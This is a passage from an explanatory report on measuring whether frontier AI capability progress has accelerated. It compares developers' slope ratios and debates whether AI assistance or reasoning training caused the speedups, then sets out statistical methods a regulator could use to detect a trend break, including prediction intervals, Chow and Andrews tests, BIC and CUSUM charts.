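| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 17 |
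| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

These figures are rough. Each is based on only two scores, most of which are uncertain by a few points either way, and different endpoints would give different rates.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that OpenAI caused most of the 2024 break. Ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set records were OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models are excluded, the best score rises by about 11 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024 and by about 16 a year over the next two years. The ratio of the two slopes is then 1.5, compared with more than 2 when OpenAI's models are included. The earlier pace of 11 points a year was already fast for the frontier, because OpenAI's rivals were still catching up with GPT-4.

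Anthropic may have sped up in 2024. Its pace rose to 17 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell by half. A straight line through all its records from Claude 2 to Sonnet 4.5 rises by about 12.5 points a year and doesn't show either change. Part of the late-2025 acceleration may therefore have been a recovery from the slower period.

The companies also did not each double their pace once. Anthropic's slope ratio is about 1.5, based on a line through its records from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 that rises by about 19 points a year. OpenAI's ratio is far above two because its pace before its 2024 jump was very slow in these data. That early pace looks slow partly because the data begin in 2023 and leave out the improvement that led to GPT-4. In another analysis, Epoch AI added a score for GPT-3.5 from 2022, and a starting point like that makes OpenAI's early pace look much faster.

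OpenAI also seems to have sped up again in October 2025, at almost the same time as Anthropic. This counts against nostalgebraist's explanation, because late adoption of a training method can't explain a speedup at OpenAI, which had already used the method for a year. A cause common to both companies would fit better. However, OpenAI then set no new record from April to at least mid-August, and its pace over the whole period since October was an ordinary 13 or 14 points a year.

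The weakest part of the argument is its claim that Anthropic adopted reasoning models late. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI's first and a month after reasoning models from DeepSeek and Google. It scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model. The method spread through the industry in a few months, and Anthropic had it well before its progress accelerated in late 2025.

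Data on training support this timing. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and so is not affected by reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. Later stages of training had therefore added about 10 points to the scores of Anthropic's models by early 2025. They had added more to OpenAI's, since GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to reasoning training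 and not to a large increase in training compute.

Nostalgebraist could still be right if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale in early 2025 and greatly expanded it later that year. Knowing how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on each model would help settle the question. Anthropic gave METR this kind of data, but it also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

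OpenAI's pretraining loss improved unusually fast in 2026, possibly because the company was catching up on delayed work. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited from two years of ordinary research all at once. Catching up in this way can make a company improve much faster than its own past trend, even if AI did none of the work.

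### The case for AI assistance

Others had credited AI assistance for Anthropic's acceleration before nostalgebraist's post. Cotra, relaying METR's conclusions, wrote that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI automation is probably the main reason it has stayed high. This is compatible with a late expansion of reinforcement learning having triggered the acceleration.

Cotra also argued that easy discoveries run out sooner at a doubled pace and that hiring cannot make up for this. She therefore estimated that AI would by now have to be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

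The match is less impressive than it looks, because employees tend to overestimate their own productivity and the fourfold gain reported for Mythos Preview was probably too high. OpenAI is also a counterexample to the general argument, because it stayed ahead of its pre-2024 pace throughout 2025, even though coding agents weren't much help for most of that year.

The timing is better evidence. Popst estimates that coding tools began to make a real difference to researchers around October 2025, which is when both Anthropic and OpenAI sped up. The late-arrival account explains only the change at Anthropic, so the change at OpenAI would need another explanation.

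Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, thought OpenAI's experience was evidence against the claim that AI help had doubled progress at Anthropic. If it had, OpenAI should have seen a large effect too, because its models were nearly as good. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI by about 900% since July and were producing far more code, but the number of experiments each of them ran had almost stopped growing. This could mean that a lack of computing power, which AI assistance cannot supply, is now holding research back.

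Tadepalli (2026) builds on that possibility in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli assumed that research computing had grown in proportion to the help from AI, which reduced AI's share to less than half. But some of the extra computing would itself be a response to AI, so AI's share depends on whether a rule counts indirect effects.

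Others take intermediate views. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a faster trend, and got slope ratios of 1.6 to 1.7. With ratios of that size, a larger model, more staff and AI assistance could all have contributed. Dprkay also noted that reinforcement learning may already take up too much of training compute for its share to double again. Popst had similarly described the 2024 acceleration as a temporary boost from expanding expensive methods that had started from a very low level.

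If Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning late, its pace of improvement should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024, or fall back once the expansion ends. If AI is doing more and more of the research, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, and other developers with comparable models should speed up too.

For now, the date of the acceleration and its likely cause both depend on whether a developer's models are compared with the frontier or with its own earlier models. Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024, when reasoning training was the obvious candidate for the cause. Anthropic's own models began improving faster in late 2025, when coding agents had just become useful, so AI looks like the cause of a similar change. A rule based on the frontier's pace would have flagged an acceleration in 2024, when AI did little of the research, and found nothing new in 2026. If the rule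 used each developer's own pace, it would have flagged Anthropic in 2026 whether the company was automating its research or expanding a method its rivals already used. Before attributing an acceleration to AI, a regulator would need to know how much each developer had spent on that method, and when.

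## Comparing a model with an extrapolated trend

A regulator can also compare a new model with a forecast. The regulator fits a curve to past scores, either from one developer or from the frontier, extends it to the new model's release date and checks how far the new score is from the curve. Because the forecast rises with time, a company cannot hide an acceleration by releasing smaller updates more often. The regulator can also detect a speedup shared by the whole industry, which a comparison with the best rival model would miss.

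### The residual and the prediction interval

The distance from the curve is the trend residual:

trend residual = score of the new model − score forecast for its release date

Models land a little above or below the curve even when nothing unusual is happening. A prediction interval is the range in which the next model should fall with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if the past pattern continues. For a straight line through n past models, the interval is the forecast plus or minus

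k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (d − m)² / S)

Here s is the typical distance of past models from the line, d is the new model's release date, and m is the average release date of the past models. S is the sum of the squared differences between their release dates and m, and k is a standard multiplier that depends on the chosen probability and the number of models. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as the forecast moves further from the data.

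Suppose a developer has released nine models, one every three months, and their scores typically lie 2 points off the trend line. The 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 4.7 points for a model released three months after the last one, and plus or minus 7.1 points for one released two years after. If the trend rises 15 points a year, the next model has to be almost four months ahead of the trend to score above the interval. One ordinary model in twenty will do so by chance.

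The formula assumes that the new score is about as reliable as the old ones, which is often false for the strongest models. The discussion of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) cites a time horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

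Errors that change every model's time horizon by the same factor do little harm. On a logarithmic scale, they move the old scores and the new one by the same amount, so the residual stays the same. Kwa and colleagues calculated that even a tenfold error in every time horizon would move their forecast dates by only about two years. Errors that mainly affect the newest models are worse, because they change the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, but METR also warned that its results depend more on modelling choices as models outgrow its tasks.

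### An abnormal point and an abnormal pace

A model outside the prediction interval is an abnormal point. An abnormal pace is a change in the trend's slope, which is slow to detect from a single residual. In the example above, a one-off jump of 6 points falls outside the interval immediately. If the developer instead speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year, its models pull ahead of the old trend line by only 5 points a year and take about 14 months to leave the interval, which widens in the meantime.

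A series of residuals gives an earlier warning than a single residual. If four successive models land 1, 2, 3 and 4 points above the line, all are inside the interval, but the steady rise suggests a faster pace. Three residuals of 6 suggest a level shift. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview's jump became weak evidence of a faster pace once Opus 4.7 landed near the old line.

### The same scores on a line and on a curve

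The residual also depends on which curve the regulator assumes. Suppose the best scores in five successive years are 100, 102, 106, 112 and 120, and the best model in the sixth year scores 130.

| Assumed trend | Forecast for year six | Residual | Time ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all five scores | 123 | 7 points | 1.4 years |
| Straight line through the last two scores | 128 | 2 points | 3 months |
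| Curve whose yearly gain grows by 2 points each year | 130 | 0 points | None |

The new model is far ahead of the first line and exactly on the curve. The yearly gains are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, so the pace rises by the same amount every year, with no break. Fitting two straight lines will still produce an apparent break, at whatever date the analyst chooses to split the data. Splitting the record at the third year gives an average pace of 3 points a year before and 8 after, for a slope ratio of 2.7. Splitting it at the fourth year gives 4 and 9, for a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios correctly show that progress is faster than it used to be, but neither is evidence of a break at the chosen date.

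Real data on time horizons leave the same choice open. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four curves to results on METR's tasks. One was the straight line of steady doubling, two could bend upward from it, and the fourth leveled off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well.

The curves gave very different forecasts of when models would reach a one-month time horizon. With steady doubling, they reach it in September 2028 on average, with a 95% range from March 2028 to May 2029. With one of the upward-bending curves, they reach it in November 2027, and with the curve that levels off, they almost never do. If a company released a model with a one-month horizon in November 2027, a regulator who assumed steady doubling would call it an abnormal jump, while one who used that upward-bending curve would consider it on trend.

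Moss used mostly recent models. When he added older ones, the data showed a visible kink around mid-2024 that a single smooth curve fit poorly. This favors a break in 2024 over decades of smooth acceleration, but it doesn't settle which curve has applied since. Anyone who bases a rule on the accelerating curve is also deciding that acceleration is normal, and no test of fit can justify that decision.

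### Whether equal steps on the scale are equally hard

Whether a trend looks straight depends on the scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the increase was larger than all previous AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Lewis thought the first reading absurd and used it to argue that a time horizon measured in minutes cannot be a measure of capability.

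The logarithmic scale is more sensible, but it treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether doublings really are equally hard, using results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler model is:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The AI's ability is a, the time a person needs for the task is t, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method makes f a straight line in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of f, requiring only that it be the same for every AI and never fall as tasks get longer.

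The curve they found is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI, a half-hour task in this set is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. If a developer's models improved at a steady pace, their true time horizons would rise quickly across the flat stretch and then more slowly, and a regulator would record a jump followed by a slowdown.

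Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them from the rest. Their method was more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly GPT-4-era models. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for the latest models.

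Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that METR's published horizons, apart from a change of units, almost perfectly match their own estimates of each AI's ability. The published trend is therefore a good record of ability, even though some of the figures in minutes are wrong. This match could fail in future because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and a set of longer tasks might have new flat or steep stretches.

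Lewis went further and suggested that the 2024 acceleration may come from the tests. METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. A long task requires getting many steps right in a row, so a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in the final score. The benchmarks behind ECI changed at about the same time. Those from 2024 onward separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do, and many test the kind of reasoning at which the new models excelled.

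Lewis called this evidence far from conclusive. ECI's equation already gives each benchmark its own steepness, which should correct for sharper tests as long as every benchmark follows the same basic S-shape. Reasoning models also scored well above non-reasoning models released around the same time, when developers had the same benchmarks available. The change in tests more likely exaggerated the 2024 break than created it.

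### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts used the trend reference on a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for abrupt advances in other technologies to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly too. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the time that had passed:

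size of jump = years of progress since the last data point − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, the jump is zero. For the same reason, if an AI developer skips a generation and its next model returns to the old trend, that model would not raise an alarm.

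To estimate the past rate, the researchers assumed that progress was linear or exponential unless it clearly was not, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. When progress sped up, they waited for a second fast advance before treating the faster pace as the new trend. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress at the past rate, and large if it equaled at least 100 years. They also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point was well outside any plausible continuation.

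They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had a large one. They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did deaths from syphilis after penicillin was introduced.

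Jumps are less common in general than in this sample, because AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have them. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. The count also depends on the assumed trend, as two of the cases show.

| Record | Assumed trend | Jumps of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage of Royal Navy ships | Linear or exponential | 11 |
| Tonnage of Royal Navy ships | Hyperbolic | 0 |
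| Land speed | One straight line | 0 |
| Land speed | Several straight lines | 4 |

Measured against a hyperbolic curve, which climbs ever faster toward a fixed date, all eleven jumps in ship size count as ordinary progress. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. For land speed, using several short lines instead of one long average has the opposite effect, because it leaves less room for sudden advances before they count as jumps.

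The land speed record also shows how a search for jumps can miss an acceleration. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record began rising by 164 miles per hour per year, up from 1.8. Yet no single record was ten years ahead of a trend drawn as one straight line.

The cut-offs would be too large to be useful for AI. At 15 points a year, ten years of progress is 150 points on ECI, which is about GPT-5's score. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 was six months of progress in two months, so it would be a jump of only four months. A rule for AI could use the same formula with cut-offs in months.

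### Comparing successive doubling times

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of gradual progress that doesn't require fitting a curve. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains it as part of a debate about how suddenly AI will transform the world. In what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

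World output now doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would be a very large acceleration, but Christiano's definition would not count it as a fast takeoff by itself. A takeoff is fast only if growth goes almost straight from today's pace to doubling within a year, without first doubling over four years. A regulator using the definition would need to know how long past doublings took, but would not have to decide whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic.

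The measure needs a true zero, because doubling is meaningless without one. World output and time horizons have one, but the zero of a capability index is arbitrary. The definition is also lenient, because going from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling makes the slope four times as steep on a logarithmic scale. A rule built this way would not flag the twofold accelerations that most of the debate about AI progress concerns.

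Growth can meet the definition of a slow takeoff and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output stays constant and AI starts at about 1% of it, total output grows by 2% in the first year, then by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in the next four. Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% within five years.

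### Whether a trend has any claim to continue

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, thought that past smoothness was a poor guide because progress often looks gradual only after someone has found the right quantity to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. A reader of the blog made a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its progress would probably look continuous on a chart of Go ratings inside DeepMind's London office from 2014 to 2018, but people outside saw a sudden leap.

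Yudkowsky also argued that a doubling time depends on how much money and intelligence people put into the work. Transistor density doubled every year and a half with a certain amount of both, but researchers who thought a million times faster would not need that long for the next doubling.

A rule needs only a forecast that someone wrote down in advance, not a law of nature. For short periods, extrapolating a trend is a reasonable way to make that forecast. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which is otherwise skeptical of extrapolation, accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. If progress then departs from the forecast, the regulator knows that something has changed and can investigate. Yudkowsky's point about transistors also supports this use of trends. If the pace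 of progress depends on the resources behind it, an unexpected rise suggests that a developer has found more resources, possibly research done by AI.

His point about hindsight is harder to answer. A general index can stay on trend while models become able to do something dangerous, so a rule that covers only departures from the trend would miss the change.

Writing down the expected score in advance helps only if the regulator leaves nothing to decide later. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves the method of extrapolation to the researchers' judgment. That is reasonable for historical research, but a company facing a ban would have an incentive to argue for a steeper curve once it knew its model's score. The regulator would therefore need to publish the data, scale, curve and width of the interval before the model came out.

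## How to tell a break in the trend from noise

Scores scatter around any forecast, so a regulator who has fixed a forecast in advance still has to decide when the deviations indicate a change in the trend. Economists developed tests for finding a break in an existing record, mainly to study changes in economic growth. Engineers developed charts for spotting a change as new measurements arrive, mainly to catch factory machines drifting out of adjustment. Both methods work best with far more data than AI developers have produced so far.

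### Fitting two lines

The usual starting point is a two-piece regression, which combines the lines before and after a trend break at date T into one equation:

score = A + b × t + D × (L + c × (t − T)) + e

As before, L is the level shift and c is the slope change. D is 0 for models released before T and 1 for later ones, and e is the error, the difference between a model's score and the fitted line. A computer finds the values of A, b, L and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Setting L to zero forces the two lines to meet at T, so the slope can change there without a jump.

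How well a line's slope can be known depends on the scatter and on how long a period the models cover:

standard error of the pace = s / √S

Here s is the typical error and S measures the spread of release dates, as in the formula for the prediction interval. Suppose s is 2 points and a developer releases a model every three months. Three models, covering half a year, give a standard error of 5.7 points a year. Five models give 2.5, and nine give 1.0.

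If the developer doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year, an analyst with three models on the new trend line can only place the new pace between about 19 and 41 points a year. This uncertainty is why the slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview varied so much.

### A date chosen in advance

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more coefficients to adjust. The Chow test checks whether the improvement is larger than luck would explain:

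F = ((SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k) / (SSE₂ / (n − m))

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, and SSE₂ is the sum around two lines. n is the number of AI models, m is the number of coefficients in the two-line fit, and k is the number of coefficients it adds to the single-line fit. For a level shift and a slope change, m is 4 and k is 2.

Suppose the squared errors of 17 models sum to 60 around one trend line and 36 around two. F is then (24 / 2) / (36 / 13), or 4.3. If the trend never changed, F would exceed 3.8 one time in twenty, so this counts as a break by the usual 5% standard. Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that the F test assumes the data are equally noisy before and after the break date, and recommends a related test that doesn't.

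The date has to come from something other than the scores. The day a company gave its researchers a new coding agent would qualify, if the regulator chose it before looking at the scores. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a doubtful choice, because many analysts became interested in that date after seeing the trend bend.

### Searching for the date

EViews, a maker of statistical software, credits Chow with the test for a break at a known date and Quandt with extending it to unknown dates, both in 1960. Quandt's method calculates the F statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. But the largest of many F values tends to be high even when the trend hasn't changed. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so this chance rises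 more slowly as dates are added, but it can still become high.

A standard test can find a break in a trend that has none if the break date is chosen by searching the data. The economist Lawrence Christiano measured how often this happens in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988). Other economists had argued that the growth trend of the US economy changed after the Second World War, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano fitted two models without a break to 158 quarters of data and used each to generate 1,000 artificial histories, with errors drawn at random from those of the fitted model. He then searched each history for the date with the largest F-statistic and applied the usual 5% cutoff, which was 3.1. The test found a false break in 98% of the histories from one model and 100% of those from the other.

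Some of these false positives arose because the standard table works badly in samples of this size, not because of the search. In the first model, the correct cutoff for a fixed date in the middle of the record was 5.5. After Christiano corrected for this, searching still produced a false break in 65% to 72% of the histories. The correct cutoff for a date chosen by searching was 10.2. In the real data, the largest F was 6.14, for the start of 1950. The chance of a value that high is 0.3% according to the standard table, but more than 40% after allowing for the search.

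Searching a shorter period only partly solves the problem. When Christiano searched the six years around the oil shock, the false-positive rate was still 17% to 20%. He also noted that a researcher who tests a single date may have picked it on the advice of someone who had looked at all the data. Anyone who now tests for a break in AI progress in April 2024 or at the release of Mythos Preview may have picked the date in the same way.

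Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out cutoffs for the largest F in large samples. Ordinary theory doesn't apply because the break date exists only if there was a break. Even the corrected cutoffs can be too low for small samples. Hansen tested about 50 years of quarterly US growth data and got a result that would occur by chance 0.8% of the time under Andrews' theory, but 10.6% in a simulation.

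A regulator with data on a few dozen AI models should therefore simulate the cutoff, as Christiano did. That means fitting one line to the data, generating artificial histories around it, running the same search on each, and setting the cutoff at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the data out of the search, because a line through very few points is unreliable. With 17 models, the search then can't find a break in the last two or three releases, where a regulator most wants to find one. Andrews later designed a test for this case that compares the errors of the latest observations with those of every earlier run of the same length. With 14 older models and 3 new ones, there are 12 earlier runs, so the new errors must be larger than those of all 12 to indicate a break at the 5% level.

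### More than one break

Progress may have changed pace more than once. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) develops tests for whether breaks exist and how many there are, allowing for errors correlated over time. An analyst can fit all the breaks together, trying every combination of dates, or find one break, split the data there and test each part again. Fitting two breaks to a record of 17 models would require estimating eight numbers (six coefficients for three lines, plus two dates), or about one for every two models.

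Another way to choose between one line and several is an information criterion, which gives each fit a penalty for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is:

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of values the analyst estimates, including any break dates, and the analyst chooses the fit with the lowest BIC. With 17 models, each extra value adds 2.8 to the BIC. A kink requires two extra values, a second slope and a date, so it has to cut the sum of squared errors by at least 28% to lower the BIC. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds only 2 for each value, so a smaller improvement in fit is enough to select a break.

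BIC is convenient because an analyst can use it to compare any number of curves. But it doesn't limit false alarms to a chosen rate, and it counts a searched break date as one more fitted parameter, although searching can improve the fit more than an ordinary parameter would. It also compares only the curves the analyst supplies. If the true path is a smooth curve and the analyst supplies only a straight line and a kinked one, BIC may favor the kinked line although no break occurred.

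### Why AI scores are harder to test

Most of these tests come from fields with long, regular data series. AI models appear a few times a year, at uneven intervals, and analysts often keep only the record-setting ones.

Keeping only record-setting scores distorts the measured pace of improvement. Suppose a developer improves by 15 points a year and releases a model every two months, with true scores of 147.5, 150, 152.5 and 155. If the second model happens to score 3 points too high, at 153, the third is no longer a record and the analyst drops it. The remaining scores make steady progress look like a spurt of 33 points a year for two months, followed by a slowdown to 6 points a year for four months.

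When records fall on irregular dates, an ordinary regression gives more weight to periods with more records. Two records that a company sets in the same week count as two data points but add little information about the yearly pace, so a burst of small releases can dominate the fit. Using one value for every calendar day solves this problem, but the hundreds of daily values still come from 17 models, so they are not independent measurements.

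Saturated benchmarks make the newest scores the least reliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set was nearly saturated and included few tasks that long. A statistical test that assumes all scores are equally noisy will give this one as much weight as the older ones.

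Errors are also correlated. A developer's successive models share methods and training data, so a benchmark that overstates one model's ability will probably overstate the next one's. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and that results within a family tend to be correlated. Several scores in a row can therefore be too high for the same reason, which looks like a break in the trend. As a rule of thumb, if the errors of consecutive models have a correlation of r, then n models provide only about as much information as n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 17 models are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones.

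### Watching for a break as models arrive

A regulator who monitors new releases must wait for an acceleration to stand out from the noise. The expected delay is:

delay = z × s / extra pace

If the standard deviation of the scores is 2 points and the limit for an abnormal score is two standard deviations, a new model must score 4 points above the old trend to reach the limit. If the pace rises from 15 to 30 points a year, scores gain an extra 15 points a year and reach the limit after 4/15 of a year, or about 3.2 months. If the pace rises only to 20 points a year, the delay is 9.6 months.

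Both figures are too optimistic. After 3.2 months, the expected score is at the limit, so half of the models released then would fall below it. For nine in ten to exceed the limit, the gap has to be 6.6 points, which takes 5.2 months. The calculation also assumes the regulator knows the old line exactly. If the regulator estimated it from nine models released three months apart, the limit must be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate, and even the expected score takes about five months to reach it. If the developer releases nothing in that time, the regulator has to wait for the next model.

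A single limit ignores all but the latest model. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from several. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a version for upward shifts, which for deviations from a trend becomes:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual − k)

The regulator raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary scatter from building up, and its best value is half the shift the regulator wants to detect. The regulator resets a negative total to zero so that an earlier run of weak models can't hide a new acceleration.

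The table compares single-model limits with CUSUM charts for a developer that releases a model every two months. It assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, a known trend of 15 points a year and k = 1. The delays are for models that land exactly on the new trend.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average number of models between false alarms | Delay if the pace rises to 30 | Delay if the pace rises to 20 |
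|---|---|---|---|
| One model 4 points above the trend | 44 | 4 months | 10 months |
| CUSUM total above 4 | 39 | 4 months | 8 months |
| One model 6 points above the trend | 741 | 6 months | 16 months |
| CUSUM total above 10 | 938 | 6 months | 12 months |

CUSUM detects small accelerations two to four months sooner than a simple limit does, at a similar rate of false alarms. It is no faster when the pace doubles, as METR estimated it did at Anthropic, because the gap from the trend then grows so quickly that the second or third model exceeds either threshold.

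Reducing false alarms delays the detection of real changes. Raising the single-model limit from 4 to 6 points makes false alarms about 17 times rarer, but it adds two months to the delay in detecting a doubling and six months for the smaller acceleration. At the 4-point limit, one model in 44 sets off a false alarm, so a regulator who monitors ten developers with six releases a year each would get more than one a year. Correlated errors would probably add more. That rate may be acceptable for the sake of faster detection if an alarm only leads to a request for more data. If an alarm stops a company's research, the regulator will want the stricter limit and will have to accept that the acceleration may be half a year old before anyone acts.

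### Epoch AI's date for the 2024 break

Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024 comes from a search for the best break date. Epoch AI used scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and fitted two connected lines at each. The best fit put the break on April 8, 2024, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

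The kinked line scored better than a single straight line on both BIC (47.0 versus 50.4, where lower is better) and AIC. The BIC figures imply that the kink cut the squared errors by about 42%, which gives an F statistic of about 10. The 5% cutoff would be 4.6 if Epoch AI had known the date of the kink in advance. Because Epoch AI searched for the date, the correct cutoff is higher, and finding out how much higher would take a simulation like Christiano's.

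Epoch AI tested the result by drawing 2,000 new samples from its 17 records, with some models appearing more than once and others left out. The kinked line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But the samples all come from data that already contain the bend, so they don't show how often noise around a straight line would produce one.

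The same method gave a wide 90% interval for the slope ratio, from 1.3 to 3.1. If a rule applied only when the rate of progress at least doubled, these data could not have settled whether it applied, even with more than a year and a half of releases after the break.

The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, and that requirement can move the date.

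Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line is steeper and starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024. Extended backward, it meets the other line about seven months earlier, in February. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to steepen before September to reach the higher scores. A jump and a faster pace that both began in September could therefore look like a single change in slope in the spring.

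### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a much wider range of explanations. It used four measures of capability:

- ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- A mathematics index built from individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and mock competition problems.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

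It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is years since the first model, and the other letters are values chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Differs between reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC favors a break | Changes at most once |
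| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

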